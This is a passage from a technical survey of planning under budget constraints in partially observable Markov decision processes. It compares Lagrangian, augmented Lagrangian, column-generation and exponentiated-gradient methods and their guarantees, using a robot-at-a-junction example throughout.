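Many methods also add (μ/2)λ² to the dual function, which speeds up convergence by pulling the multiplier towards a single point. This term also makes the result less safe, because the cost at the new minimum exceeds the budget by μλ. With μ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the junction robot would exceed its budget by about 0.018. The designer can compensate by giving the algorithm a slightly smaller budget.

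The augmented Lagrangian instead penalises the square of the excess. Writing [x]₊ for max(x, 0), the planner maximises

V_R(π) − ( [λ + c(V_C(π) − d)]₊² − λ² ) / (2c)

and then sets λ to [λ + c(V_C(π) − d)]₊. At the junction with c = 10 and λ = 0, the first policy has a cost of 0.258, which moves the multiplier straight to 1.583. The second policy is the exact optimum, and it is unique, because the squared penalty discourages "always cross" even at λ\*.

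The drawback is that the planner no longer has an ordinary POMDP to solve. The penalty depends on the whole policy's expected cost, so no fixed reward per step can represent it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the Bellman equation, the basis of dynamic programming, then doesn't directly apply. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, repeatedly replace the penalty with a linear approximation (the Frank-Wolfe method) and solve each approximate problem by dynamic programming. The same method should work for a CPOMDP, but each update of the multiplier would require solving several POMDPs.

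### Damping the multiplier

Engineers often keep the objective and change the multiplier update in line 3. The plain update adds up all past excess, which control engineers call integral control. A PID controller adds a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the excess is changing. Stooke and colleagues proposed this approach in 2020, and *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) develops it. Müller and colleagues note that the 2020 proposal had experimental successes but no guarantees.

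*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that, for equality constraints, a multiplier update with proportional and integral terms reproduces the policy updates of an augmented Lagrangian method. For inequality constraints, which include budgets, the paper only hypothesizes this equivalence.

Damping would not fix the junction example. Except at prices where policies tie, an exact solver returns a deterministic policy, so no rule for choosing prices can produce the policy that crosses on "occupied" with probability 1/6. Damping helps when the policy changes gradually and the multiplier lags behind it. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses this lag by adding an extra penalty while the policy is over budget. The penalty is proportional to the excess, and weaker where the cost changes steeply with the policy's parameters,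 since a strong correction there could overshoot. In the paper's navigation and locomotion experiments, its policies returned to safety faster than those of competing methods.

### Guarantees for the final policy

A last-iterate guarantee covers the policy an operator would deploy. Three results from 2026 give such guarantees for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. In the table, ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. In every row except the last, it is also the permitted excess cost.

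| Method | Main assumptions | Work needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Dual descent with entropy, policy solved accurately at each multiplier | Slater condition, exact policy values | 1/ε² policy updates |
| The same, with one policy update per multiplier | As above | 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε³·⁵ from a good starting policy |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Every state has a positive starting probability | 1/ε⁶ policy updates |
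| FlexDOME (entropy plus a safety margin) | Slater condition, fixed horizon | 1/ε⁴ iterations, with zero excess cost |

The first two rows come from the dual descent paper by Lu and colleagues. Their algorithm solves the entropy-regularised problem once more at the final multiplier and returns the resulting policy, so a converged multiplier does yield a usable policy here. The simpler version, with one policy update per multiplier, works because λ changes so little at each step that a policy nearly right for the old multiplier is nearly right for the new one. With n policy updates per multiplier and a good start, the exponent on 1/ε is 2 + 3/2ⁿ, so most of the gain comes from the first few updates. Halving ε still takes 4 times as much work at the best of these rates and 32 times as much at 1/ε⁵.

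The third row is from the augmented Lagrangian paper, which also tests its method on simulated robots. The method did about as well in those tests as established algorithms that lack such guarantees. So a method without a proof can still work in practice, but its user has to check the final policy's cost separately.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduced FlexDOME, an algorithm for an agent that learns the model as it goes. The algorithm uses a budget slightly tighter than the real one. If the margin is larger than the remaining error, the policy stays within the real budget, so this theorem can guarantee zero excess, while the others guarantee only that the excess is at most ε.

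None of these theorems applies directly to a CPOMDP with infinitely many reachable beliefs, but the obstacles differ.

- **Dual descent.** The policy update changes the action probabilities at every state, which is impossible to carry out one by one for infinitely many beliefs. The constants in the main lemmas involve the number of actions and not the number of states, so the convergence argument itself may well carry over. Lu and colleagues also cover policies built from a fixed set of features, but the features must then represent the relevant value functions to within order ε⁴ at every state and action. For ε = 0.1 that is about 0.0001, and nothing guarantees that a short list of features achieves it over all beliefs.
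- **Augmented Lagrangian.** The bound contains 1/ρ_min, where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state. A CPOMDP agent starts from one belief, or a few after its first observation, so ρ_min is zero and the bound is infinite.
- **FlexDOME.** The agent estimates the model by counting its visits to each state. It can't see the hidden states, and it may never hold the same belief twice.

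One way around this problem is to approximate the CPOMDP by a finite CMDP whose states are short windows of recent observations and actions, as Zaccaria and colleagues do for their average-iterate guarantee. The dual descent theorem could apply to that CMDP, with the approximation error added. The augmented Lagrangian theorem still could not apply, because each episode starts with a single observation, so every longer window has a starting probability of zero.

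### When slack hides excess

The average guarantee for the dual subgradient method bounds the sum of V_C(πₖ) − d over all steps. A policy that underspends contributes a negative number, which cancels some other policy's excess. The usual name for this sum is weak violation. Strong, or cancellation-free, violation adds up only the positive parts:

weak: Σₖ (V_C(πₖ) − d)  strong: Σₖ [V_C(πₖ) − d]₊.

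In the junction cycle, the excess of 0.20 and the five savings of 0.04 cancel. After 600 steps, the weak violation is 0, while the strong violation is 20 and keeps growing at the same rate.

When the positive part is taken after summing, slack in some terms can still cancel violations in others. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) defines violation this way. So do Zaccaria and colleagues, who state that their bounds ensure neither feasibility at each iteration nor the performance of the final policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that strong violation is always at least as large as weak violation, so a bound on strong violation also bounds weak violation.

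Müller and colleagues explain that a strong bound limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. If the strong violation after N episodes is at most √N, then at most √N/ε of those episodes can use a policy that exceeds the budget by ε or more. For ε = 0.05, that is at most 20% of the first 10,000 episodes and 2% of the first million. A weak bound allows half of all episodes to be unsafe indefinitely, as long as the other half are cautious enough to offset them.

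Their own algorithm, based on the augmented Lagrangian, achieves a strong violation of order √N. It needs a policy known to be safe by a known margin, which it first runs repeatedly to gather data. Later methods drop this requirement. According to Zuo and colleagues, earlier last-iterate methods of this kind had strong violations of order N⁰·⁹³ and N^(6/7), which grow only slightly slower than N.

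FlexDOME keeps the total strong violation nearly constant, however long the run. Its margin shrinks like t^(−1/6) at episode t, no faster than any of the algorithm's errors, so the margin eventually covers them all and only early episodes add to the total. The margin also reduces reward, and the loss adds up to order N^(5/6) over N episodes. Shrinking the margin tenfold takes a million times as many episodes. In experiments on random problems with 20 states, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because it was too conservative. FlexDOME then had almost no violation while the other methods oscillated, with a slight loss of reward when the safety threshold was fixed. These results support the design but don't test the margin schedule used in the theorem.

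The benefit also appears in a simpler setting, where an agent chooses among ready-made controllers. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), a method with a cancellation-free bound settled within 1,000 episodes on a simulated quadrotor. The comparison method took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and more than half of its violation occurred during that period.

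Even a strong bound limits only each policy's expected cost, so safe runs can still offset collisions within a single policy.

### Learning at two or three speeds

Deep reinforcement learning rarely solves line 1, even approximately. Instead, it updates the policy's parameters θ and the multiplier together, using noisy estimates from sampled runs. Stochastic approximation is the theory of such noisy updates, and in its classical proofs the two updates run at different speeds.

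Suppose the policy has step size aₖ and the multiplier has step size bₖ. Both sequences must add up to infinity, so that the algorithm can travel any distance, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The ratio bₖ/aₖ must also go to zero. For example, aₖ = k^(−0.6) and bₖ = k^(−0.9) meet all three conditions. The multiplier eventually changes so slowly that it is nearly fixed while the policy adapts, and the policy is nearly settled for each value of the multiplier. This separation develops gradually, since the policy's step size is only about 4 times the multiplier's at step 100 and about 63 times at step one million. A three-timescale method adds a still faster update for the estimates of the policy's value.

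In the limit, the fast update climbs the gradient of the Lagrangian until the gradient is zero. If the Lagrangian is concave in θ, that point is the best policy for the current multiplier, and the slow update is the dual subgradient method. With a neural network, the Lagrangian usually isn't concave, so the policy may stop at a local maximum. Its Lagrangian value can then be lower than D(λ), and the inequality that related the average reward to p\* no longer holds. The remaining guarantee is convergence to a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions, where no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement.

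The wide junction from the previous section shows how weak this can be. The robot has no memory and moves with the same probability p at both steps, for a reward of p² and a cost of 0.3p² + 2p(1 − p). A budget of 0.35 allows p to be at most 0.21 or at least 0.96. The policy with p = 0.21 satisfies the first-order conditions with a multiplier of 0.34, but it earns only 0.046, while always moving earns 1. Small changes to p can't lead from the first policy to the second without exceeding the budget, because the cost rises to 0.59 along the way.

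Classical timescale proofs usually don't give a convergence rate either. Belouadah and colleagues give one for *CSPO*, of order 1/ε⁶ with the multiplier capped, but it too is for convergence to an approximate first-order point, not to the best policy within the budget.

### Signs that no policy meets the budget

If the budget is infeasible, every policy exceeds it and line 3 raises the multiplier at every step. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) applies this argument to constraints on each state separately. If no policy meets the limit at a state, the update drives that state's multiplier to infinity. In practice, programmers cap the multiplier. *FAWAC* (2024), which also uses a multiplier for each state, treats an infinite value as a sign of infeasibility but holds the multiplier at a fixed maximum.

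Suppose the junction robot blocks traffic when it stays, at a cost of 0.15. The lowest-cost policy is to cross on "clear" and stay on "occupied", which costs 0.06 + 0.38 × 0.15 = 0.117, so no policy meets the budget of 0.1. Once the multiplier passes about 2.1, the robot always follows the lowest-cost policy, and with a step size of 1 the multiplier keeps growing by 0.017 per step. The budget would have to rise by the same 0.017 for a policy to meet it.

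A multiplier that sits at its cap is weaker evidence that the budget is infeasible, because the cap may be too low. The budget in the original junction problem is feasible, but a cap of 1 would hold the multiplier at 1 and the robot would always cross. Raising the cap distinguishes the two cases here, because the average excess disappears in the original problem but stays at 0.017 in the infeasible one.

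A multiplier that grows without limit doesn't prove that no policy meets the budget, either. With the parked van and a budget of zero, a feasible policy exists, but no finite multiplier is optimal. The multiplier would also behave in much the same way if some policy met the budget but the policy update failed to find one that does.

The dual function can prove that no feasible policy exists. If rewards are never negative, every feasible policy earns at least 0, and D(λ) is at least that policy's reward, so a negative D(λ) rules out any feasible policy. With the traffic cost, D(λ) = 0.62 − 0.017λ for large λ, which is negative above λ ≈ 36.5. Line 3 would take about 2,000 steps to raise λ that far, but the planner can instead solve the POMDP once at λ = 40. It can also ignore the reward, minimise the expected cost, and check whether the minimum exceeds the budget. Without an exact solution,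 the first test needs an upper bound on D(λ) and the second a lower bound on the minimum cost, because an approximate solver may miss a policy that meets the budget.

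## What can a planner guarantee when the model is known?

The dual subgradient method must solve an ordinary POMDP at every multiplier, which is hard even when all the transition and observation probabilities are known. In the worst case, no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy, or even one within a fixed factor of the optimum. Planners therefore have weaker guarantees, and several may return a policy that exceeds its budget.

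### Limits that apply to every planner

A computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time when the agent sees the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden and the horizon is finite. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes all of NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for these POMDPs would also solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Even after unlimited precomputation, an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory at run time.

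Solving a CPOMDP is at least as hard as solving a POMDP, since a CPOMDP becomes an ordinary POMDP when its budget is too loose to rule out any policy. Checking whether any policy meets the budget is no easier than solving a POMDP, because it means minimising an expected cost, which is a POMDP.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) prove in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that, with an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. This holds for discounted, undiscounted and average rewards. It also holds when the objective is to avoid a set of states, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a chance constraint over an infinite run is feasible. For undiscounted objectives, even approximating the best value is undecidable.

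Settling for a fixed fraction of the optimum doesn't help in the worst case. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) considers horizons as long as the number of states. Its simplest proof, for policies that use only the latest observation, starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is NP-complete. The proof constructs a POMDP that passes through the clauses one by one. The agent observes only the name of a variable and chooses "true" or "false". Without memory, it has to give the same answer whenever that variable comes up, so it reaches the end exactly when its answers satisfy every clause.

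Suppose that reaching the end earns a reward of 20 and failing earns 1. If the formula can be satisfied, an algorithm that guarantees at least a tenth of the optimum must earn at least 2, so its policy must reach the end. The algorithm would therefore answer the NP-complete question. The same argument works for any fraction if the final reward is large enough. For policies that use the whole history, the best value can be approximated in polynomial time only if P = PSPACE, which is even less likely than P = NP.

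These are worst-case results. A fast algorithm can't be guaranteed to do well on every POMDP, but Lusena and colleagues stress that it may still do well on many.

### What discounting and short horizons rescue

Discounting makes approximation possible, although the threshold question remains undecidable. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, everything from step H onwards adds at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the total reward or the total cost. A planner can therefore ignore those steps and solve the problem for the first H steps. The resulting policy loses reward and exceeds the budget by at most that amount each.

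However, H can be large. With γ = 0.95, a maximum total reward of 20 and an error of 0.1, H is 104. With two actions and two observations, there are about 4 × 10⁶² histories of that length. The hardness result of Lusena and colleagues also covers discounted rewards, because they make the final reward large enough to cancel the discounting. Truncation avoids that result only by fixing the scale of the rewards and measuring the error on that scale, not as a fraction of the optimum.

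A short, fixed horizon helps more, because the number of histories is then polynomial in the number of actions and observations. If the policy may randomise, the exact linear programme can be written over histories instead of beliefs and solved in polynomial time. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard for horizons of two or more steps, as noted earlier.

### Exact dynamic programming with pairs of vectors

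Planners for ordinary POMDPs use the fact that a fixed plan's expected reward is linear in the belief. If α(s) is the plan's expected reward from state s, its expected reward at belief b is Σₛ α(s) b(s), written α · b. A planner can therefore store each plan as one vector and, at any belief b, choose the one with the largest α · b.

Isom and colleagues store two vectors per plan, α_r for reward and α_c for cost. At the junction, with states ordered as (free, occupied), crossing has α_r = (1, 1) and α_c = (0, 1). After the observation "clear", the probability of "occupied" is 0.097, so crossing has an expected reward of 1 and an expected cost of 0.097.

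To extend the horizon by one step, the planner builds new plans by choosing a first action and, for each observation, a stored plan to follow next. From N stored plans, this produces |A| · N^|Ω| new ones. With two actions and two observations, the count grows from 2 to 8, 128, 32,768 and more than two billion at step 5, so the planner must prune after every step. It keeps a new plan only if, at some belief, the plan meets the budget and earns more reward than every other stored plan that also meets it. This test is a linear programme in an ordinary POMDP but a mixed-integer programme here, because it needs a binary variable for each rival plan to record whether that plan is within the budget.

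Kim and colleagues found two faults in the pruning rule. It compares only deterministic plans, and it deletes any plan that is over budget at every belief, even if the agent would rarely use it. Suppose a repair always has a cost of 1, the agent needs it in one run in ten, and the budget is 0.5. A policy that repairs only when necessary has an average cost of 0.1, but the planner has already discarded the repair.

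Their corrected rule deletes a pair only if, at every belief, some random mixture of other plans has no higher cost and at least as much reward. This removes both faults, but each test becomes a minimax problem with quadratic constraints, which is slow to solve. On a three-state version of quickest change detection, the original rule reached at most six steps and the corrected rule at most five.

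### Planning at sampled beliefs

Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a method that needs less computation and plans only at a finite sample of points. Each point is a pair (b, d) of a belief and an admissible cost, the running allowance described earlier. One update at a point has four steps.

1. For each action a and observation o, set aside an allowance of P(o | b, a) · (d − C(b, a))/γ.
2. Find the mixture of stored plans that earns the most after o without exceeding that allowance. This is a small linear programme.
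3. Add up the results over the observations to get one candidate plan for each action.
4. Mix the candidates in the best way that keeps the total cost within d, and store those with positive weight.

With K budgets, step 4 keeps at most K + 1 plans for each sampled point, so the number of stored plans stays bounded and the running time grows linearly with the horizon.

Step 1 divides the allowance among the observations in proportion to their probabilities, the same rule that reduced the junction robot's reward earlier. Kim and colleagues knew that this split was not ideal, but finding the best one would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

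When the policy runs, the agent solves a linear programme for its current belief and allowance, draws a plan from the resulting mixture, and resets the allowance for the rest of the run to that plan's expected cost. The allowance may rise or fall depending on the draw, but its average stays the same.

On the change-detection problem, 500 sampled points were enough to plan beyond ten steps, with results close to those of the exact method. The sampling method also handled a 1,945-state problem in which a dialogue system sells flight tickets. Issuing a wrong ticket had a cost of 1, and speech recognition failed 20% of the time. With a tighter cost budget, the system spent more turns asking questions before it issued a ticket.

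No theorem bounds the cost of the final policy. Kim and colleagues warn that this cost can exceed the budget because the planner estimates it from sampled beliefs. They suggest using upper bounds on cost instead of the estimates where exceeding the budget matters, but did not test this.

### A linear programme over sampled beliefs

Poupart and colleagues also sample beliefs, but they can measure how far the result is from optimal. Their planner starts with the initial belief and the "corner" beliefs, in which the agent is certain of the state. It then repeats the following steps.

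1. Whenever an action and an observation lead to a belief outside the sample, write that belief as a weighted average of sampled beliefs, preferring nearby ones.
2. Treat the weights as transition probabilities and solve the linear programme for occupancy measures.
3. Turn the solution into a finite-state controller with one internal state for each sampled belief. After each observation, the controller moves to an internal state drawn at random according to the weights.
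4. Compute the controller's true reward and costs by solving linear equations over pairs of internal state and hidden state.
5. Add beliefs that the controller can reach but the sample represents poorly.

The value of the linear programme is an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the budget. Replacing a belief with a random draw from sampled beliefs is like giving the agent extra information about the state, which can't lower the best achievable value. At any fixed multipliers, the problem is an ordinary POMDP whose value is convex in the belief, so averaging over other beliefs can't lower that value. The true reward of any controller that meets the budget is a lower bound, and planning can stop once the two bounds are close.

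It is essential that the controller meets the budget, as the junction example illustrates. Suppose the sample contains only the two corner beliefs after the reading, which are certainty that the junction is free and certainty that it is occupied. After "clear", the robot's belief that the junction is occupied should be 0.097. The planner instead assigns the robot the "free" corner with probability 0.903 and the "occupied" corner with probability 0.097. The linear programme then gives a value of 0.8, as if the robot could see the junction.

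The real controller only draws a guess about the junction. It always crosses when the guess is "free" and a third of the time when the guess is "occupied". Its true reward is also 0.8, so the two bounds appear to match exactly, but its true cost is 0.195, almost twice the budget.

Poupart and colleagues prove that the true cost may be above or below the budget, and they advise against using a controller that exceeds it. Their stopping rule compares only the rewards, so an implementation has to check the cost separately. To bring the true cost down to an acceptable level, they lower the budget artificially by binary search. That would fail here, because even with an artificial budget of zero the controller still crosses whenever it guesses "free", at a true cost of 0.143. With the two real beliefs, 0.097 and 0.632, added to the sample, the linear programme returns the optimal policy, which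 has a reward of 0.683.

Poupart and colleagues give an informal proof that the method converges to the optimum as the number of beliefs goes to infinity. The proof gives no convergence rate, so it does not bound the number of beliefs needed for a given accuracy.

They compared the linear programme with Kim and colleagues' method on nine benchmark problems, with a time limit of about 1,000 seconds. The older method found no policy within the budget on five of them, because it could not plan far enough ahead before the time limit. The linear programme stayed within the budget on all nine. Its upper and lower bounds met on three problems, including the ticket problem, so those solutions are optimal to the precision reported. The gap between the bounds varied considerably on the other six.

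| Problem | States | True reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tickets | 1,945 | −2.51 | −2.51 |
| Query (smaller version) | 27 | 543 | 551 |
| Machine maintenance | 256 | 58.9 | 65.0 |
| Tiger grid | 36 | 0.00 | 2.49 |

The problem with 36 states has a much wider relative gap than the one with 1,945, so the number of states is a poor predictor of how well a sample of beliefs will do.

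Linear programmes also make it easy to add other requirements, such as that the policy be deterministic. Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022) used them to compare deterministic and randomised policies. For infinite horizons, requiring a deterministic policy tended to lower the reward but hardly affected the running time. For finite horizons, it tended to increase the running time but hardly affected the reward.

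### An approximation scheme for short horizons

An operator who insists on a deterministic policy and has a short horizon can get a stronger guarantee. For a problem with one budget and non-negative rewards, Khonji and colleagues give an algorithm that never exceeds the budget and earns at least 1 − ε times as much as the best deterministic policy, for any ε > 0.

The algorithm works on the tree of possible action and observation sequences. Each sequence that ends in an action has a reward and a cost, equal to the expected reward and cost of that last action multiplied by the probability of the observations before it. The planner can compute these values in advance because they don't depend on what the policy does elsewhere. A policy is a set of these sequences with at most one action after each observation, and it can include a sequence only if it also includes that sequence's predecessor.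 Choosing a policy is therefore a knapsack problem with extra rules about which items may go together.

Let n be the number of sequences that end in an action, and P the largest reward of any one sequence. The algorithm rounds every reward down to a multiple of εP/n, so the total reward can take only about n²/ε different values. For each value, a table records the smallest cost at which a policy can reach it, and the planner picks the highest value whose cost is within the budget. Rounding loses at most εP in total. If the planner first removes sequences that could never fit within the budget, the optimum is at least P, so the loss is at most a fraction ε of the optimum. The policy stays within the budget exactly because the costs are not rounded.

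The running time is of order n³/ε, and n grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions, five observations and ε = 0.1, three steps require about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations and five steps about 3 × 10¹⁸. Khonji and colleagues cite self-driving vehicles, which plan only a few seconds ahead, but report no experiments. The policy may stop before the horizon if it has used up the budget, so the agent needs a safe way to stop, such as an underwater glider floating to the surface.

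### Column generation

The remaining two methods use an ordinary POMDP solver to handle the hidden state, and handle the budget by mixing the policies it returns. Column generation, which Walraven and Spaan applied to CPOMDPs in 2018, alternates between two steps. First, the planner solves the small linear programme to reweight the stored policies and get a multiplier for each budget. The POMDP solver then finds the best policy at those multipliers, and the planner adds it to the stored policies.

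At the junction, this reaches the optimum in three rounds, starting from a robot that never crosses.

| Policies in the collection | Reward of the best mixture | Multiplier | Solver's policy | Upper bound D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | 0 | 0 | Always cross | 1 |
| The above and "always cross" | 0.333 | 3.33 | Cross on "clear" | 0.753 |
| The above and "cross on clear" | 0.683 | 1.58 | Nothing better | 0.683 |

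Each mixture meets the budget, so its reward is a lower bound on the optimum, and D(λ) is an upper bound. When the solver finds nothing better than the current mixture, the two bounds are equal and the mixture is optimal. With a finite horizon there are finitely many deterministic policies, and every round either adds a new one or stops, so the method must finish, though it may first have to collect an enormous number of policies. Kalagarla and colleagues note that the analysis of these algorithms shows they converge to the optimum but does not relate the error to the number of rounds.

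The mixture stays within the budget throughout only if the planner starts with a feasible policy and computes every cost accurately. The planner can find a feasible policy, if one exists, by minimising expected cost alone. Using an approximate solver is less harmful than using inaccurate costs. If the solver also gives an upper bound on the best Lagrangian value, that bound still limits how far the mixture's reward can fall below the optimum.

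### Exponentiated-gradient updates

Kalagarla and colleagues use a different rule for the multipliers, one with a known convergence rate. They designed their planner for the temporal-logic problems described earlier, and it also allows a second constraint on an expected total. Only the way the constraints are built is specific to logic.

The designer first chooses a limit B on the sum of the multipliers. With two constraints, each multiplier starts at B/3, leaving the remaining third unassigned. Each of K rounds then has three steps.

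1. Solve the POMDP in which the multipliers price the constraints, and call the resulting policy πₖ.
2. Estimate gᵢ, the amount by which πₖ violates constraint i. This is negative if the policy has room to spare.
3. Multiply each λᵢ by exp(ηB gᵢ), then rescale the multipliers and the unassigned part so that together they add up to B again.

At the end, the planner returns the mixture that draws each of the K policies with equal probability. Since the update multiplies instead of adding, the multipliers never become negative and their sum never exceeds B. (The published formula appears to omit B from the exponent, which would make the steps B times too small for the theorem below.)

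Step 1 requires a reward at each step, but whether a run satisfies the formula is determined only at the end. Kalagarla and colleagues show that if the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, a reward of λ(1 − γ)/γ for every step spent in an accepting state of the automaton can replace the final score. With γ = 0.99, that reward is λ/99 per step. Any solver for discounted POMDPs can then carry out Step 1.

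### What the theorem promises

Let p\* be the best reward that meets the constraints and R_max the best reward when the agent ignores them. Let G be at least as large as any possible |gᵢ|. With an exact solver, exact estimates and step size η = √(log 3 / (2KB²G²)), define

Δ = 2BG √(2 log 3 / K).

The mixture's reward is then at least p\* − Δ, and it violates each constraint by at most

(R_max − p\* + Δ) / B.

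The proof treats the multipliers as a sequence of guesses updated by a no-regret method, so their average result is within Δ of that of the best fixed multipliers chosen in hindsight. Each πₖ maximizes the Lagrangian for its own multipliers. Since the Lagrangian is linear in both the mixture and the multipliers, averaging over the K rounds shows that no multipliers within the limit B can push the mixture's Lagrangian below p\* − Δ. The mixture therefore cannot violate a constraint badly, because putting all of B on that constraint would push the Lagrangian below this bound.

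Halving Δ takes four times as many rounds, and each round requires solving another POMDP. A larger B tightens the bound on violations but increases Δ. Part of the violation bound, (R_max − p\*)/B, does not shrink with more rounds. At the junction with B = 5, this part is 0.317/5 ≈ 0.063, so even after infinitely many rounds the theorem guarantees only that the expected cost is at most 0.163, against a budget of 0.1.

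This part disappears if the Slater condition holds and B is larger than the sum of the optimal multipliers, written λ\*. Let v be the mixture's largest violation. The proof shows that its reward is at least p\* + Bv − Δ. The argument about the value of a larger budget shows that its reward is at most p\* + λ\*v. Combining them gives

v ≤ Δ / (B − λ\*).

At the junction, λ\* is 1.58 and no policy is more than 0.2 over or under the budget, so G can be 0.2. With B = 5, and log 2 replacing log 3 because there is one constraint, about 4,700 rounds guarantee a violation of at most 0.01. The designer can then remove the violation by giving the planner a budget of 0.09, which lowers the best reward by 0.016. Column generation found the exact answer here in three rounds, but there is no comparable general bound on how many rounds it needs.

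### How solver error enters the bounds

Kalagarla and colleagues' first version of this work, in 2022, assumed an exact solver and exact estimates. The 2023 version allows for errors in both. Suppose that each policy falls short of the best Lagrangian value by up to e_s, and that each estimate of a constraint is wrong by up to e. The theorem still holds if Δ is replaced by

Δ + e_s + 4Be.

The reward bound includes the solver's error e_s in full and the estimation error e multiplied by 4B. Dividing every term by B gives the violation bound, where these errors contribute e_s/B and 4e. A poor solver therefore mostly lowers reward. Poor estimates can also lead to constraint violations, and raising B doesn't reduce the 4e term.

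The solver's error is often known. Kalagarla and colleagues used SARSOP, which plans at sampled beliefs and returns a bound on how far its policy is from optimal. Estimation error is harder to control, because they measured the constraints by simulation. With 200 simulated runs and a true probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.032. If e is that large and B is 50, the term 4Be is about 6.5, while the rewards in the corresponding experiment were close to 1, so the reward guarantee is uninformative. This calculation is pessimistic because errors in independent simulations partly cancel over many rounds, which the theorem's bound doesn't reflect.

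The theorem gives no guarantee if no policy satisfies the constraints. The planner still has an estimate of each policy's violation, and averaging these estimates the mixture's violation, so the designer can see how far the mixture is from satisfying the constraints.

### Experiments with temporal-logic tasks

Kalagarla and colleagues tested the planner on five small grid worlds with 16 to 116 states, using automata with three to five states. They set each required probability at about 90% of the highest achievable probability.

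| Task | Required probability | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and avoid obstacles, with a noisy sense of location | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reach one of two places, with follow-up duties at the second | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Reach a goal and avoid an object in an unknown place | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Visit two places in an order the agent has to find out | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Two agents with one-way lanes and no collisions | 0.70 | 0.72 |

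Three of the five mixtures fell short of the requirement, by up to 0.04. This is consistent with a theorem that guarantees only approximate satisfaction, but an operator with a hard limit would have to set the requirement higher than the level they need.

In the second task, they also varied B. With a required probability of 0.7, the mixture achieved 0.69 at B = 5, 0.71 at B = 50 and 0.72 at B = 500, while the reward fell only from 1.14 to 1.11. The pattern was the same for required probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The theorem predicts this trend but doesn't strictly cover the runs, because they used a step size of 2, and the theorem requires about 0.007 for B = 10, G = 1 and K = 100. They chose the larger step because it converged faster in practice.

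In the third task, the object to avoid is in one of two corners, and the agent's sensor works much better near one of them. The agent usually passes by that corner first, learns where the object probably is, goes to its goal and then collects reward in the safe corner. The planner found this detour without any special instruction. However, the multiplier fell over the rounds while the policies satisfied the formula, until one policy ignored the constraint and collected a high reward. The multiplier then rose again, the same cycle as in the junction robot example. Such policies remain in the mixture, so the agent disregards the object in a small share of runs.

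In three of the five tasks, simulating the policies took longer than finding them, and in the third it took 98% of the running time. A faster POMDP solver would have made little difference there. Evaluating the policies by solving linear equations, as Poupart and colleagues do, would also avoid the simulation noise, if the solver returns its policies as finite-state controllers of manageable size.

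### The guarantees compared

For short horizons, a planner can both strictly enforce the budget and bound the lost reward. For longer problems, column generation with exactly computed costs is probably safest when the budget is strict, and exponentiated-gradient updates are better when the designer needs to know in advance how many POMDPs to solve. Planners that search from the current belief while the agent acts avoid solving the whole problem beforehand, but they need different kinds of guarantees.

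| Method | What converges | Does the returned policy meet the budget? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamic programming, original pruning | The best plan for each finite horizon, among deterministic plans that survive the pruning | Yes, for the planned horizon | Up to \|A\| · N^\|Ω\| new plans per step, with an integer programme to test each |
| Exact dynamic programming, corrected pruning | The best randomised plan for each finite horizon | Yes, for the planned horizon | As above, with a harder test for each plan |
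| Planning at sampled beliefs and allowances | Nothing proved | Not guaranteed | Linear in the horizon, with at most K + 1 plans per sampled point |
| Linear programme over sampled beliefs | Upper bound and true reward, without a rate | Only if a check of the true cost confirms it | One large linear programme per round, plus many small ones |
| Approximation scheme for short horizons | Reward within a fraction ε of the best deterministic policy | Yes | Order n³/ε, with n exponential in the horizon |
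| Column generation | Lower and upper bounds on the best reward, without a rate | Yes, if the costs are exact and the first policy is feasible | One POMDP and one small linear programme per round |
| Exponentiated-gradient updates | Average reward, with an error of order 1/√K after K rounds | Nearly, with a known bound on the excess | K POMDPs, plus an evaluation of each policy |

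## What is guaranteed when the agent re-plans as it acts?

The planners in the previous section work out a policy for the whole problem before the agent moves. An online planner searches only from the agent's current belief, takes one action, receives an observation and searches again. It can handle much larger problems because it spends no time on situations the agent never reaches, but its guarantees are weaker. The theorem for the best-known online CPOMDP method applies only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. An online planner must also decide how much budget the agent should have left after each observation, and some natural choices make the agent abandon its own optimal plan.

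### Searching from the current belief

*Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) describes an early online method that Undurti and How published in 2010. The method looks ahead a fixed number of steps, estimates the cost beyond that point with a cautious policy computed offline, and then prunes the branches that look unsafe. It needs an explicit model of the problem, which limits the size of the problems it can handle.

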